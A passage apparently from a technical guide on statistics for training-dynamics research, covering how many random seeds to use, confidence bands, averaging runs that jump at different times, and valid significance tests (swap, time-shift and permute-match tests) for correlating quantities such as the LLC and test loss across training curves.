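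The standard deviation is hard to estimate from only a few seeds. With three seeds, the true value could plausibly be 0.5 to 6.3 times the estimate. That range narrows to 0.6 to 2.9 times with five seeds and 0.7 to 1.8 times with ten. The margins of error given earlier for chains also apply to seeds, falling from ±2.5 standard deviations with three to ±1.2 with five. A useful interval requires at least about five seeds, and ten is a much better default for models that train in minutes.

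Error bars at two checkpoints are a poor guide to the change between them, because the same runs contribute to both. Suppose the LLC falls by 3 on average between two checkpoints, and the size of the fall has a standard deviation of 2 across the ten seeds. The bars of ±3.6 at the two checkpoints overlap heavily. But computing the change within each seed removes the differences in overall LLC level between runs, and the confidence interval for the average fall is then 3 ± 1.4, which excludes zero.

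This also affects how many seeds a study needs. By the three-standard-error rule used earlier for chains, detecting an average change of size $\Delta$ within runs requires $9d^2/\Delta^2$ seeds, where $d$ is the standard deviation of the change. In this example, that is 4 seeds. Comparing two separately trained groups, such as models with different learning rates, requires $18s^2/\Delta^2$ seeds per group, where $s$ is the standard deviation between runs. If $s = 5$ and the difference is 3, each group needs 50 seeds.

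#### Bands around a whole curve

Researchers usually join the bars at successive checkpoints into a shaded band. A pointwise 95% band has a 95% chance of containing the true average at any checkpoint chosen in advance, but a smaller chance of containing the whole true curve. If the curve varies as much as five independent points would, that chance is $0.95^5$, or 77%. With twenty independent points, it is 36%. So a pointwise band suits a claim about step 20,000, but a claim that there is a bump somewhere in the curve needs a whole-curve band, which is wider.

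The bootstrap can produce both pointwise and whole-curve bands. Each repeat draws $S$ seeds at random, with replacement, from the $S$ available and averages their complete curves. After perhaps 10,000 repeats, the middle 95% of the averages at each checkpoint form a pointwise band. For a whole-curve band, each repeat also records the largest gap between its average curve and the original average curve, with the gap at each checkpoint measured in standard errors at that checkpoint. The band extends either side of the original curve by the number of standard errors that 95% of these largest gaps stay below.

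A bootstrap should resample seeds, not checkpoints or chains, because the seeds are the replicates. What to resample is less obvious in Fehlauer and colleagues' study, which measures how much *pairs* of models differ. Five seeds give ten pairs, but each seed appears in four of them, so the pairs are not independent. The bootstrap should therefore draw the seeds first and then form the pairs.

The bootstrap is useful for quantities whose error has no simple formula, such as the location of a peak, but its intervals are too narrow with few seeds. For an average of normally distributed values, the simple 95% bootstrap interval contains the true average about 85% of the time with five seeds, 90% with ten and 93% with twenty. The usual confidence interval is better for an average at a single checkpoint.

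### Runs that jump at different times

An average curve can have a shape that no run followed. Suppose the test accuracy of a modular-addition model jumps from near 0% to near 100% within 500 steps, and the jump happens around step 20,000, with a standard deviation of 3,000 steps across seeds. At any step, the average accuracy is roughly the share of runs that have already jumped. The average takes about 7,700 steps to climb from 10% to 90%, so it looks like gradual learning even though every run learned abruptly.

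A standard deviation band does not correct this impression. At step 20,000, only about 7% of runs are in the middle of a jump, and the others are close to 0% or 100%. But the average is 50% and the standard deviation is nearly 50 points, so a reader might wrongly conclude that runs are scattered around 50%.

Peaks suffer too. If each run has a bell-shaped LLC peak of height $h$ and width $w$, and the peak times have standard deviation $s$, the peak in the average has height

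$$h\,\frac{w}{\sqrt{w^2+s^2}}.$$

With $h = 10$, $w = 1{,}000$ steps and $s = 3{,}000$ steps, the average peak is only 3.2 high and about three times as wide as the peaks in individual runs. The 100-seed average from Cullen and colleagues may have the same problem, so its peak may be lower and wider than the peak in a typical run.

Averaging can also hide the order of events. If the LLC peaked 500 steps before the jump in every run, the averaged peak would be at step 19,500 and the averaged accuracy would pass 50% at step 20,000. Most readers would call these events simultaneous on curves that are thousands of steps wide.

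Aligning the runs on the jump before averaging fixes this. The researcher locates the jump in each run with a fixed rule, such as the first checkpoint with test accuracy above 50%, then shifts that run's curves so that the jump is at step zero. In the example, the averaged accuracy curve is steep again, and the averaged LLC peak regains its full height 500 steps before the jump. If the gap between the peak and the jump varied between runs, the averaged peak would still be too low and too wide.

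She should date the event on one curve and look for a feature in the other. If she shifts each LLC curve so that its highest point is at zero, the average will peak at zero even when the curves are pure noise. The highest of 100 independent normal values is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the false peak would be large.

An aligned plot leaves out runs in which the event never happened and hides how much its timing varied between runs, so both need to be reported separately. With twenty seeds or fewer, it is also practical to draw every run as a thin line, so readers can see whether the average resembles any individual run.

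### Patterns that appear in only some runs

Sometimes the question is how often a pattern occurs, such as the LLC peaking before the model generalises. If a quarter of runs show the pattern, the chance that none of three seeds shows it is $0.75^3$, or 42%. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once takes 11 seeds, the smallest $S$ for which $0.75^S$ is below 0.05. A pattern that occurs in one run in ten would take 29 seeds.

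The same arithmetic limits what a researcher can conclude when every run agrees. If the true share of runs with the pattern is $p$, the chance that all $S$ runs show it is $p^S$. Any $p$ for which $p^S$ is above 5% remains plausible.

| Seeds | Chance of missing a pattern found in 25% of runs | If every seed shows a pattern, its true frequency may be as low as |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42% | 37% |
| 5 | 24% | 55% |
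| 10 | 6% | 74% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 86% |

So "all three seeds showed the peak" is compatible with a peak that occurs in fewer than half of runs.

When some runs show the pattern and others don't, a suitable confidence interval is the Wilson interval,

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2S} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{S}+\frac{z^2}{4S^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{S}},$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed share and $z = 1.96$ for 95%. If 5 of 20 runs show the pattern, the interval is about 11% to 47%. The simpler textbook formula, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/S}$, breaks down when none or all of the runs show the pattern, because it then gives an interval of zero width.

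Estimating a frequency therefore takes many more runs than estimating an average. In Lakkapragada's experiment, 168 of 500 runs grokked, which puts the frequency between about 30% and 38%. With only twenty runs, one could barely distinguish a rare behaviour from one that happens half the time. Researchers should also set the rule for deciding whether a run shows the pattern before they look at the curves, since one or two borderline cases can change the count substantially.

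### How much do language models vary between seeds?

The largest public resource for this question is PolyPythias. Van der Wal and colleagues trained nine new versions of Pythia at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Including the originals, there are ten seeds per size.

Training was mostly stable. A run counted as an exception if its final accuracy on four tasks was more than two standard deviations from the mean of the ten seeds of that size. Only seeds 3 and 4 of the 410M model met this criterion, and they were also the only runs with sudden spikes in training loss. Two runs out of ten give a Wilson interval of 6% to 51% for the failure rate, so we know that such failures happen at this size, but not how often.

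This search would have been impossible with five seeds, because an extreme run also inflates the standard deviation. With five values, none can be more than 1.8 standard deviations from the mean, however far it is from the other four. With few seeds, looking at the individual runs is better than relying on a rule based on standard deviations.

An outlier can also dominate a comparison across runs. Van der Wal and colleagues divided each run into five states, based on statistics of its weights, and used the time spent in each state to predict final accuracy. At 410M, the prediction explained 99% of the variation between seeds. But the five times always add up to the same total, so there are effectively four predictors, and with ten runs, four unrelated predictors would explain 44% on average. The 99% mostly reflects one very bad run, because the fitted score for seed 4 was 2.80 standard deviations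 below the mean, and the maximum possible for one of ten values is 2.85.

The timing of the transitions between states varied greatly with model size. At 160M, the first transition happened at step 2,000 in every seed, though the exact steps may differ slightly because the checkpoints there are 1,000 steps apart. At 410M, it happened at step 18,000 on average, with a spread of 22,600 steps, even without the two outliers. A spread larger than the mean suggests that some runs changed state much later than the rest, in which case neither number describes a typical run.

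Van der Wal and colleagues found that models trained with different seeds had similar accuracy, but their answers to individual questions matched only moderately. They measured this agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000 and then settled near 0.5. They suspect that the early peak arose because all the models were giving the same wrong answers. Tracking accuracy may therefore require far fewer seeds than tracking a model's behaviour on particular inputs.

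Fehlauer and colleagues measured this disagreement by computing the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the full predictions of pairs of models. They had limited computing power, so they used five of the ten PolyPythias seeds at each model size. The divergence is zero when two models assign the same probabilities to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and it grows as their predictions differ.

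The models hardly changed until about step 16, and then converged until step 256 as they all learned how common each token is. Between steps 256 and 2,000 they moved apart while learning to use context, and after that they slowly reconverged. The larger models reconverged faster, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had begun. Loss fell throughout, even while the models were moving apart. Predictions of rare words varied more between seeds than predictions of common ones.

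The number of seeds needed can change during training and with the data. A pilot study that measures the spread across seeds only at the final checkpoint may greatly underestimate the spread in the middle of a transition, and transitions are usually what interest interpretability researchers.

Fehlauer and colleagues chose seeds 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, so their 410M results include one of the two outlier runs, which appears in four of the ten pairs. A random choice of five seeds would miss both outliers 22% of the time.

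#### Initial weights and data order

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) varied the initial weights and the data order separately in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. They trained 300-million-parameter models on 200 million tokens, five for each kind of variation.

| What varied | Standard deviation of the final loss |
|---|---|
| Initial weights and data order | 0.0082 |
| Initial weights only | 0.0076 |
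| Data order only | 0.0072 |

If the two sources acted independently and their effects added, varying both would give a standard deviation of about 0.0105. The measured value is lower, and Kim and colleagues note that this fits earlier findings that a small disturbance is enough to cause most of the variation in the final loss. Five runs are too few to be sure, because the 95% interval for the first standard deviation alone runs from about 0.005 to 0.024, which includes 0.0105 and both of the other values.

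Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found much larger variation in benchmark scores when he trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens with eight seeds. Scores varied by up to 4% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, and by 9% on FDA, a test of extracting information from documents. The variation remained large when he fixed the data order and changed only the initial weights. Perplexity, a measure based on the loss, was relatively stable. If the 9% is the range over eight runs, the standard deviation is about 3 points, and two single runs of the same training recipe would differ by more than 4 points about a third of the time.

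Both studies suggest that fixing one source of randomness does not make runs much more alike. Most claims are about new runs in general, so it makes sense to vary both the data seed and the initial-weight seed by default. Varying one seed at a time helps show where a difference comes from. PolyPythias includes three extra runs at 160M that vary only the data seed and three that vary only the initial-weight seed, though three runs give only a very rough estimate of a standard deviation.

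### When runs are expensive

Training one 3-billion-parameter model took Yamaguchi and colleagues about 1,136 hours of GPU time. Training with ten seeds with the warm-up and ten without would have taken nearly 23,000 hours for one model size and one mixture of training data. They repeated only one comparison at this size, with three seeds.

The researchers instead spread most of their runs over different conditions, covering four data mixtures at three model sizes. The bracket warm-up raised the average benchmark score in ten of the twelve combinations, made no difference in one and lowered the score in one. This is fairly good evidence that the warm-up usually helps, and twelve different conditions are probably more informative for that claim than twelve seeds of one condition. The design is weaker at explaining exceptions. Both combinations without a gain used the OLMo3 data mixture, and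 the researchers could not identify what about the mixture caused this. With only one pair of runs per combination, bad luck could also explain the result.

Few seeds can be enough when an effect is large compared with the known variation between runs. Kim and colleagues estimated that two training recipes would approach losses of 3.43 and 3.34 with unlimited computing power. Estimates of this kind varied by at most 0.02 across three seeds, so seed variation alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 0.09. But they would have needed about 13 seeds per recipe to detect a difference of 0.01 in the loss of single models, given a standard deviation of 0.0082. A single well-measured run can also refute a universal claim, such as the claim that the LLC *always* peaks before a model generalises.

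Public checkpoints also provide replicates without training new models. Van der Wal and colleagues list ten GPT-2 runs with 600 checkpoints each, and MultiBERTs, a set of 25 BERT models, only five of which have intermediate checkpoints.

Limited compute is a much weaker reason to run few seeds when the models are small. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, studied how a two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters organises different kinds of tokens as it trains. Their main text shows one seed, and an appendix shows three more, whose overall development they call remarkably similar. Four seeds are much better than one, but even if all four show a pattern, it could still occur in as few as 47% of seeds overall. Modular-addition models need so little compute that researchers can train hundreds of them, as Cullen and colleagues and Lakkapragada did.

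If LLC sampling takes too much compute, the researcher can train twenty models, record the loss and accuracy of all of them, and estimate how the LLC changes during training for only eight. She can still use all twenty runs to measure how often the model generalises and how widely the timing varies. She should pick the eight at random before looking at any curves, because choosing the runs with the cleanest jumps would make the LLC results look more consistent than they are.

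## Which significance tests remain valid for training curves?

A significance test estimates how often unrelated curves would match as well as the observed ones. It is valid at the 5% level if it gives a false positive in at most 5% of studies with no real link. For training curves, "unrelated" means independent across whole runs, not across checkpoints. The tests differ mainly in where they get the unrelated curves. Some generate them from a single run, which requires assumptions that most training curves violate, while others take them from other seeds.

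### Shuffling checkpoints

The simplest test shuffles the checkpoints of one curve, recomputes the correlation with the other curve, and repeats this many times. If $k$ of $N$ shuffles give a correlation at least as high as the original, the p-value is $(k+1)/(N+1)$. The null hypothesis is that the curves are independent and that every order of the checkpoints was equally likely. The second part is already known to be false, because training never produces a loss curve that jumps at random between early and late values.

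Suppose two unrelated curves fall steadily over 100 checkpoints and correlate at 0.95. Shuffling the checkpoints of one curve gives correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so none of 9,999 shuffles will come close to 0.95, and the p-value will be 0.0001. Almost any two falling curves would give the same p-value.

Shuffling can fail even when a curve has no trend. Yuan and Shou (2022), in *Data-driven causal analysis of observational biological time series*, simulated pairs of independent island populations, some drifting as random walks and others fluctuating around an equilibrium. Shuffling gave false positive rates between 30% and 92%. They suggest the test remains common partly because some popular software uses it by default.

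Holding out checkpoints does not solve the problem either. A researcher might fit a regression of test loss on the LLC using most checkpoints, then check its predictions on the rest. Harris tried this approach on his simulated neurons and an unrelated, smoothly drifting behavioural variable. When he held out random time points, the neurons appeared to improve the prediction in every simulation. They still appeared to improve it in 92% of simulations when he held out continuous blocks, and in 61% when he predicted only later blocks from earlier ones.

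### Differencing and detrending

Differencing replaces each curve with its changes from one checkpoint to the next, and detrending subtracts a fitted line or smooth curve. The researcher then applies the ordinary correlation test to the two resulting series. The null hypothesis is that these series are independent, and the test also assumes that at least one of them has no autocorrelation left.

Differencing works well for straight lines, which it turns into constants, and for random walks, which it turns into independent steps. It does not remove an exponential decay, because the changes in an exponential decay also decay exponentially. For example, two curves that fall as $e^{-t/20}$ and $e^{-t/30}$ over 100 checkpoints have a correlation of 0.99, and so do their changes. Subtracting the best-fitting straight line from each curve leaves two U-shaped remainders, which also correlate at 0.99.

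More elaborate methods can also fail. Harris fitted a model that predicts each value from the one before, then ran the standard test on the prediction errors. The test still gave too many false positives, because his series contained shifts that such a model does not describe. He warns that the method has to remove autocorrelation very accurately, and recommends checking it on data with no real association. A researcher with several seeds can easily do this by applying the whole procedure to the LLC from one seed and the test loss from another, and counting how often the result is significant. If the rate is far above 5%, the procedure has left some of the shared trend in place.

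Differencing also amplifies estimator noise. Suppose the true changes in the LLC have a standard deviation of 0.5 and correlate at 0.9 with the changes in test loss. If each LLC estimate has independent sampling noise with a standard deviation of 1, the difference between two estimates contains two such errors, which together have a standard deviation of 1.4. The measured correlation is then

$$0.9\times\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{0.5^2+2\times1^2}} = 0.3.$$

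If the true LLC has a standard deviation of 10 over the whole run, the same noise lowers the correlation between the levels by only 0.5%. A weak correlation between changes may therefore be due more to the sampler than to the model. Running more chains reduces the noise. Taking differences over several checkpoints also helps, as long as the LLC keeps moving in the same direction, because the true change grows with the gap while the noise stays the same.

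### Time shifts

Another way to get an unrelated curve is to shift one of the two curves in time. If the LLC and the test loss are linked at each moment, they should match better when aligned than when one is delayed by a few checkpoints. Unlike shuffling, shifting preserves a curve's autocorrelation.

Harris (2020), in *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series*, and Yuan and Shou (2024), in *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series*, independently developed a version with a guaranteed false positive rate. Yuan and Shou call it the truncated time-shift test. Its null hypothesis is that the curves are independent, and it assumes that at least one of them is stationary. The steps are:

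1. Choose a maximum shift $r$ in advance, and cut $r$ checkpoints from each end of one curve.
2. Correlate the remaining part with every stretch of the same length from the other curve, which should be the stationary one. This gives $2r+1$ correlations, for shifts from $-r$ to $r$.
3. Count the shifts, including zero, whose correlation is at least as large as the unshifted one. Call this number $B$.
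4. Reject the null hypothesis at level $\alpha$ if $B/(r+1) \le \alpha$.

With 100 checkpoints and $r = 19$, each correlation uses 62 checkpoints. The result is significant at the 5% level only if the unshifted correlation exceeds all 38 others. Values of $r$ from 20 to 38 waste data because $B$ still has to equal 1, so the next useful value is 39.

We divide by $r+1$, even though there are $2r+1$ correlations, because neighbouring shifts give similar correlations and so are not independent comparisons. Here, a shift is a local maximum if it has a higher correlation than every other shift up to $r$ steps away. Two local maxima can't be within $r$ steps of each other, so any $r+1$ consecutive shifts contain at most one. If the null hypothesis holds and the sliding curve is stationary, every shift has the same chance of being a local maximum, so that chance is at most $1/(r+1)$. Dividing by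 $2r+1$ instead could nearly double the false positive rate.

Yuan and Shou tried the test on ten kinds of simulated series, eight of them stationary or very probably stationary. It kept the false positive rate within 5% for all ten, while each of the other methods compared exceeded 5% for at least one stationary system. However, it has lower power, especially for detecting simple linear links.

#### Where time shifts fail

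Most training curves are not stationary. If both curves simply decline, shifting one along the other often changes the correlation steadily in one direction. About half the shifts then give a higher correlation than the unshifted pairing, so the test result is not significant.

A false positive is more likely when both curves tend to change around the same point in every run. Yuan (2023), in *Rigorous and flexible statistical tests for correlations*, simulated such a pair with 400 points. One series rose from 1 to 5 between points 150 and 250, and the other had occasional spikes that were five times as likely in that interval. The two series were otherwise independent, but the truncated time-shift test gave false positives more often than the intended 5%. In modular addition, the same thing could happen if every run groks at around step 20,000 and some unrelated quantity also tends to change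 then. The curves would match best with no shift in nearly every seed.

Yuan fixed this by subtracting the trend, shifting only the remainder, and adding the trend back in its original position. This is valid if the trend is the same in every repeat and the researcher knows what the trend is. For training curves, the researcher would have to estimate the trend from many seeds, and with many seeds the swap test is simpler and requires fewer assumptions.

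Some researchers wrap the end of the shifted curve around to its beginning so that no data are lost. In a loss curve, this puts the low final loss next to the high initial loss. The jump makes the shifted curves match worse, so the original match looks unusually good. Harris found many more false positives with wrapping than without it. Phase randomisation, which splits a curve into sine waves and shifts each by a random amount, also assumes stationarity. In Yuan and Shou's 2022 simulations, its false positive rate was 4% when its assumptions held and 21% when the series was not stationary.

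Time shifts are therefore most useful for testing whether the LLC and the loss fluctuate together on a plateau late in training. A researcher cannot establish from one run that the plateau is stationary, because stationarity is a property of the distribution over runs. With several seeds, the researcher can at least check that the average and the spread across seeds stay constant over the window.

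### The swap test

The swap test takes its unrelated curves from other seeds. The LLC from seed 1 and the test loss from seed 2 come from independent training runs, so any correlation between them comes from what all runs have in common. If the LLC and the test loss are linked within runs, their curves should match better when they come from the same run than when they come from different runs.

The null hypothesis is that the LLC history and the test-loss history are independent across seeds. The test does not assume stationarity, a normal distribution or any particular kind of autocorrelation. It only requires the runs to be exchangeable, meaning that relabelling the seeds would not change the probability of any result. The steps are:

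1. Correlate the LLC with the test loss within each seed, and average the results.
2. Re-pair the curves, so that each LLC curve gets a test-loss curve from some seed and each test-loss curve is used once. Average the correlations again.
3. Repeat this for all $n!$ possible pairings, including the original one.
4. The p-value is the share of pairings whose average is at least as high as the original.

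Here is an invented example with four seeds. Each row is one seed's LLC curve, each column is one seed's test-loss curve, and the diagonal contains the pairs from the same run.

| | Test loss, seed 1 | Test loss, seed 2 | Test loss, seed 3 | Test loss, seed 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLC, seed 1 | **0.95** | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| LLC, seed 2 | 0.87 | **0.90** | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| LLC, seed 3 | 0.89 | 0.84 | **0.94** | 0.86 |
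| LLC, seed 4 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.87 | **0.91** |

The same-run correlations average 0.925, but curves from different runs also average 0.86, so most of the match comes from the shared shape of training. Of the 24 pairings, the original has the highest average, so the p-value is 1/24, or 0.042. The second-highest average, $(0.95+0.92+0.94+0.85)/4 = 0.915$, comes from swapping the test-loss curves of seeds 2 and 4.

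With so few seeds, a small change in one correlation can change the test's conclusion. If the correlation between the LLC of seed 4 and the test loss of seed 2 were 0.90 instead of 0.85, the second-ranked pairing would rank above the original pairing and the p-value would double to 0.083.

A permutation test that re-pairs LLC curves with test-loss curves across $n$ seeds has a smallest possible p-value of $1/n!$. However strong the link is, that limit is about 0.17 for three seeds, 0.042 for four and 0.008 for five. Ten seeds give about 3.6 million pairings, but a random sample of $N = 9{,}999$ is enough. The p-value is then $(k+1)/(N+1)$, where $k$ is the number of sampled pairings that align at least as well as the real one. A researcher can also test a single run by comparing its LLC curve with the test-loss curves of all $n$ seeds, but the smallest p-value is then $1/n$, so reaching 0.05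 takes 20 seeds.

#### What the swap test can detect

Write each seed's LLC curve as the average over seeds plus a deviation, $X_i = \bar X + x_i$, and do the same for the test loss. Let $X\cdot Y$ mean multiplying two curves checkpoint by checkpoint and adding up the products. If seed $i$ gets the test-loss curve of seed $\pi(i)$, the total match is

$$\sum_i X_i\cdot Y_{\pi(i)} = n\,\bar X\cdot\bar Y + \sum_i x_i\cdot y_{\pi(i)}.$$

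The first term is the same for every pairing, because the deviations add up to zero. So however closely the two average trajectories resemble each other, that resemblance cannot affect the p-value. Only the deviations matter: whether a run whose LLC is unusually high at some point also has an unusual test loss there. (Correlations behave in much the same way, except that they also rescale each curve.)

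A real link can therefore go undetected if it is identical in every run. If the LLC determines the test loss but all the seeds follow almost the same path, the deviations are mostly sampling noise. Every entry in the table is then about equally high, and the p-value could be anything, so a non-significant swap test does not show that the curves are unrelated. Similarly, if all the runs use the same data order, fluctuations caused by particular batches appear in every run, and the test treats them as part of the average trajectory.

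The deviations can be linked in the opposite direction from the averages, so the researcher should state in advance which direction she expects. If she has no prediction, she can test both directions and double the smaller p-value, but with four seeds the doubled value is always above 0.05.

#### What a significant result can mean

A significant swap test shows that the two curves share something specific to each run, but this may be a common cause. In grokking, the most likely common cause is how quickly each run generalises. Some seeds generalise at step 15,000 and others at step 25,000, and everything that changes during generalisation shifts with them. Any two of the LLC, the weight norm and the test loss would then probably pass the swap test.

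Harris gives similar examples from neuroscience. If recording quality and the animal's performance both decline from session to session, the neurons will seem to be related to the behaviour. Pooling training runs with different learning rates or model sizes is the equivalent mistake. Both curves shift earlier in faster runs, so the test detects the learning rate. Swapping curves only between runs with the same configuration avoids this problem.

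Shared measurement error can also produce a significant result. If the researcher computes the LLC and the training loss from the same batches, the two curves share errors within a run but not across runs.

If she has measured the suspected common cause, she can try to remove its influence. Harris describes an approximate test for this. Let $Z$ be the third curve, for example the weight norm. For each pair of runs $i$ and $j$, take the test loss $Y_i$ and subtract whatever a linear fit to $Z_i$ and $Z_j$ explains, leaving a remainder $R_{ij}$. Then compare how well this remainder matches the LLC from its own run and from the other run:

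$$G_i = \frac1n\sum_j\big[\rho(X_i,R_{ij})-\rho(X_j,R_{ij})\big].$$

If the LLC has no link with the test loss beyond $Z$, the values of $G_i$ average zero, and an ordinary t-test can check whether they do. The method assumes that $Z$ affects the test loss linearly and in the same way in every run. A jump in the test loss could easily violate that assumption, so the result is less reliable than the swap test's.

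### Permute-match tests for very few seeds

Yuan also modified the swap test for studies with very few replicates, so that it uses more of the information in the table. The LLC has a *perfect match* if every LLC curve correlates more strongly with the test loss from its own run than with the test loss from any other run, which means that the diagonal entry is the largest in each row of the table. The test loss has a perfect match if the diagonal entry is the largest in each column.

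If the LLC and the test loss are unrelated, it is very unlikely that every LLC curve will match the test-loss curve from its own run best. For fixed test-loss curves, let $p_i$ be the probability that an LLC curve best matches the test-loss curve from run $i$. If the two quantities are unrelated, these probabilities are the same for every LLC curve, and the best matches are independent. The chance that all $n$ LLC curves best match their own runs is then $p_1p_2\cdots p_n$. Since the probabilities add up to 1, this product is largest when they are all $1/n$, so the chance is at most $1/n^n$.

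There are two ways to turn this into a test:

- In the sequential version, the researcher decides in advance which of the two curves to check first. If that curve has a perfect match, the p-value is $1/n^n$. If only the other one does, it is $2/n^n$.
- In the simultaneous version, the p-value is $2/n^n$ if either curve has a perfect match.

If neither has a perfect match, both versions use the ordinary swap-test p-value. This fallback needs no correction for running an extra test, because a perfect match occurs only when the original pairing beats all the others.

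| Seeds | Swap test | Simultaneous version | Sequential version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.074 | 0.037 |
| 4 | 0.042 | 0.0078 | 0.0039 |
| 5 | 0.0083 | 0.00064 | 0.00032 |
| 6 | 0.0014 | 0.00004 | 0.00002 |

The four-seed example does not have a perfect match because the LLC of seed 2 matches the test loss of seed 4 best, at 0.92, which is also the highest value in its column. The p-value stays at 0.042. If the 0.92 were 0.89, both curves would have a perfect match and the p-value would be 0.0039.

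At the 5% level, permute-match tests are more powerful than the swap test only with three seeds, and only in the sequential version. With four or more seeds, they detect a link at that level exactly when the swap test does. They are more useful at stricter thresholds. At the 1% level with four seeds, for example, the swap test cannot detect a link, but either permute-match version can. Simulations with three to five replicates, each with 100 time points, a linear trend and correlated noise, followed this pattern.

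Power also depends strongly on autocorrelation. Suppose the curves have no trend, the true correlation within runs is 0.3, and all 100 checkpoints are independent. Three seeds would then give a perfect match for the LLC in roughly 90% of studies. If autocorrelation reduced the 100 checkpoints to about 10 effective observations, that rate would fall to roughly a quarter. Three seeds can therefore be enough in principle, but smooth training curves would need a much stronger correlation within runs.

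Yuan applied the method to three ten-minute videos of young zebrafish swimming in groups of ten, to test whether groups swim faster when the fish point in the same direction. Speed and alignment correlated positively even when they came from different videos, so a single correlation would have been misleading. But each video's speed matched its own alignment best, giving $p = 1/27 \approx 0.037$. The result stayed significant when the analysis used only the beginning of each video, as long as that was at least the first 20 seconds. An ordinary test on the three pairs of video averages was significant at only about a third of these lengths. The different lengths reuse the same three videos, so the continued significance shows that the result is stable but doesn't count as replication.

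Permute-match tests require runs to be independent and come from the same distribution, which is slightly stronger than exchangeability. Subtracting the average over seeds from every curve before testing makes the curves dependent, so the $1/n^n$ bound may not hold. The swap test remains valid after this subtraction.

### Setting one signal at random

An experimenter who controls one of the signals can generate as many unrelated versions of it as she likes. Harris calls this the pseudosession method and considers it the most reliable of those he compares. It works with a single run, requires no assumptions about the measured curve, and can show causation.

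A researcher can randomise a training setting that may affect a model's LLC, even though she can't set the LLC directly. Suppose she divides training into 20 blocks of 1,000 steps and randomly picks 10 to have higher weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights. The null hypothesis is that the weight-decay schedule has no effect on the LLC. She computes the average change in the LLC during high-decay blocks minus the average change during the others. She then draws 9,999 new schedules in the same way, recomputes the difference for each from the same LLC curve, and finds the share of these differences that are at least as large as the original. A trend in the LLC doesn't invalidate the test, because every schedule is applied to the same curve.

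She can run the same test on the test loss. If weight decay clearly changes the test loss but has no detectable effect on the LLC, this is evidence against the claim that the LLC tracks the test loss. If both change, the result is consistent with the claim, but weight decay may be affecting each separately.

She could also randomise whole runs, for example by giving 6 of 12 seeds the higher weight decay throughout. There are 924 ways to choose the six, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001. This design suits effects that build up slowly, which may not appear within one block.

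The analysis is harder if the random choice depends on how training is going. For instance, the researcher might raise weight decay with probability 0.8 when the test loss has stalled and 0.2 otherwise. Schedules drawn without regard to the test loss are then not a fair comparison.

Harris and Miller (2023), in *Conditional Randomization Tests for Behavioral and Neural Time Series*, deal with this by redrawing the random choices from their distribution given everything else in the record, including later events. They simulated a task in which a subject presses a button for a reward, and tested whether the subject could see a signal. For two strategies that ignored the signal, the test gave false positives in 48 and 45 of 1,000 simulations. For a strategy that used the signal, it gave a correct detection in 997 of 1,000. They also show that redrawing each choice given only past events, which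 they call tangent randomisation, is not valid for every test statistic.

Their method requires knowing how the equipment responds to each random choice. In training, nobody knows exactly how the test loss will respond to a change in weight decay. The method is therefore practical only if the null hypothesis is that the schedule affects nothing in the record. Under that hypothesis, the researcher can simply redraw each choice with the probability that applied at the time.

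Harris (2022), in *The martingale Z-test*, offers an alternative that needs only those probabilities. Let $R_t$ be 1 if block $t$ had high weight decay and 0 if not, let $p_t$ be the probability of high decay in that block, and let $B_t$ be the change in the LLC during the block. The test adds up

$$S = \sum_t B_t\,(R_t-p_t).$$

If weight decay has no immediate effect on the LLC, each term averages zero whatever happened before. Each block contributes a variance of $B_t^2\,p_t(1-p_t)$. The researcher fixes a total variance $V$ in advance, stops adding blocks once their variances total $V$, and compares $S/\sqrt V$ with a standard normal distribution. She has to fix $V$ first because a run could otherwise settle down just when the sum happens to be large, which would preserve a false positive.

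Harris recommends a $V$ large enough to include about 30 contributions of similar size. This is hard to achieve in training, since the LLC may change a lot in a few blocks and hardly at all in the rest.

### Many metrics, lags, windows and layers

All these guarantees apply to a single test. A researcher who makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false positive. Five metrics, four layers and three time windows already make 60 comparisons, before she tries any lags.

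The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. For 20 comparisons at the 5% level, each p-value must be below 0.0025, which takes at least six seeds with the swap test or five with a permute-match test. Time-shift tests also need longer curves under this correction. Yuan and Shou show that testing $m$ lags requires a maximum shift of at least $m/\alpha - 1$. For five lags at the 5% level this is 99, so the curve needs more than 198 checkpoints. Testing several lags can still be worthwhile if the right one is uncertain. In one of their simulations the true lag was 2, and testing lags 0 to 4 with the correction detected the link 88% of the time, while testing only lag 0 or lag 4 usually missed it. Picking the best-matching lag and then testing only that one would be invalid.

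#### The maximum-statistic method

Bonferroni is too strict when the metrics resemble one another, as the LLCs of neighbouring layers often do. The swap test allows a better correction, based on the largest result across all metrics:

1. For each re-pairing of the seeds, move the test-loss curves and keep all the metrics from one run together.
2. Compute the average correlation for every metric. Express it as the number of standard deviations above that metric's own mean over all the pairings, since some metrics share more of the average trajectory than others.
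3. Record the largest of these values.
4. The corrected p-value for a metric is the share of pairings whose largest value is at least as high as that metric's value in the original pairing.

This method accounts for overlap between the metrics, because every re-pairing preserves the relationships between them. If ten metrics are nearly copies of one another, the correction is almost the same as for one metric. The smallest corrected p-value is still $1/n!$, however many metrics there are. With five seeds and 20 metrics, the corrected p-value can be as low as 0.008, whereas the smallest Bonferroni-corrected p-value from a swap test is 0.17. The same procedure works for lags, windows and layers, provided the researcher includes every comparison she tried.

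#### False-discovery control

Bonferroni and the maximum-statistic method limit the chance of even one false positive. In a screen of 144 model components, a researcher may be willing to accept a few false leads as long as most of the list is real. False-discovery control limits the expected share of false positives among the reported results. The usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

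$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q,$$

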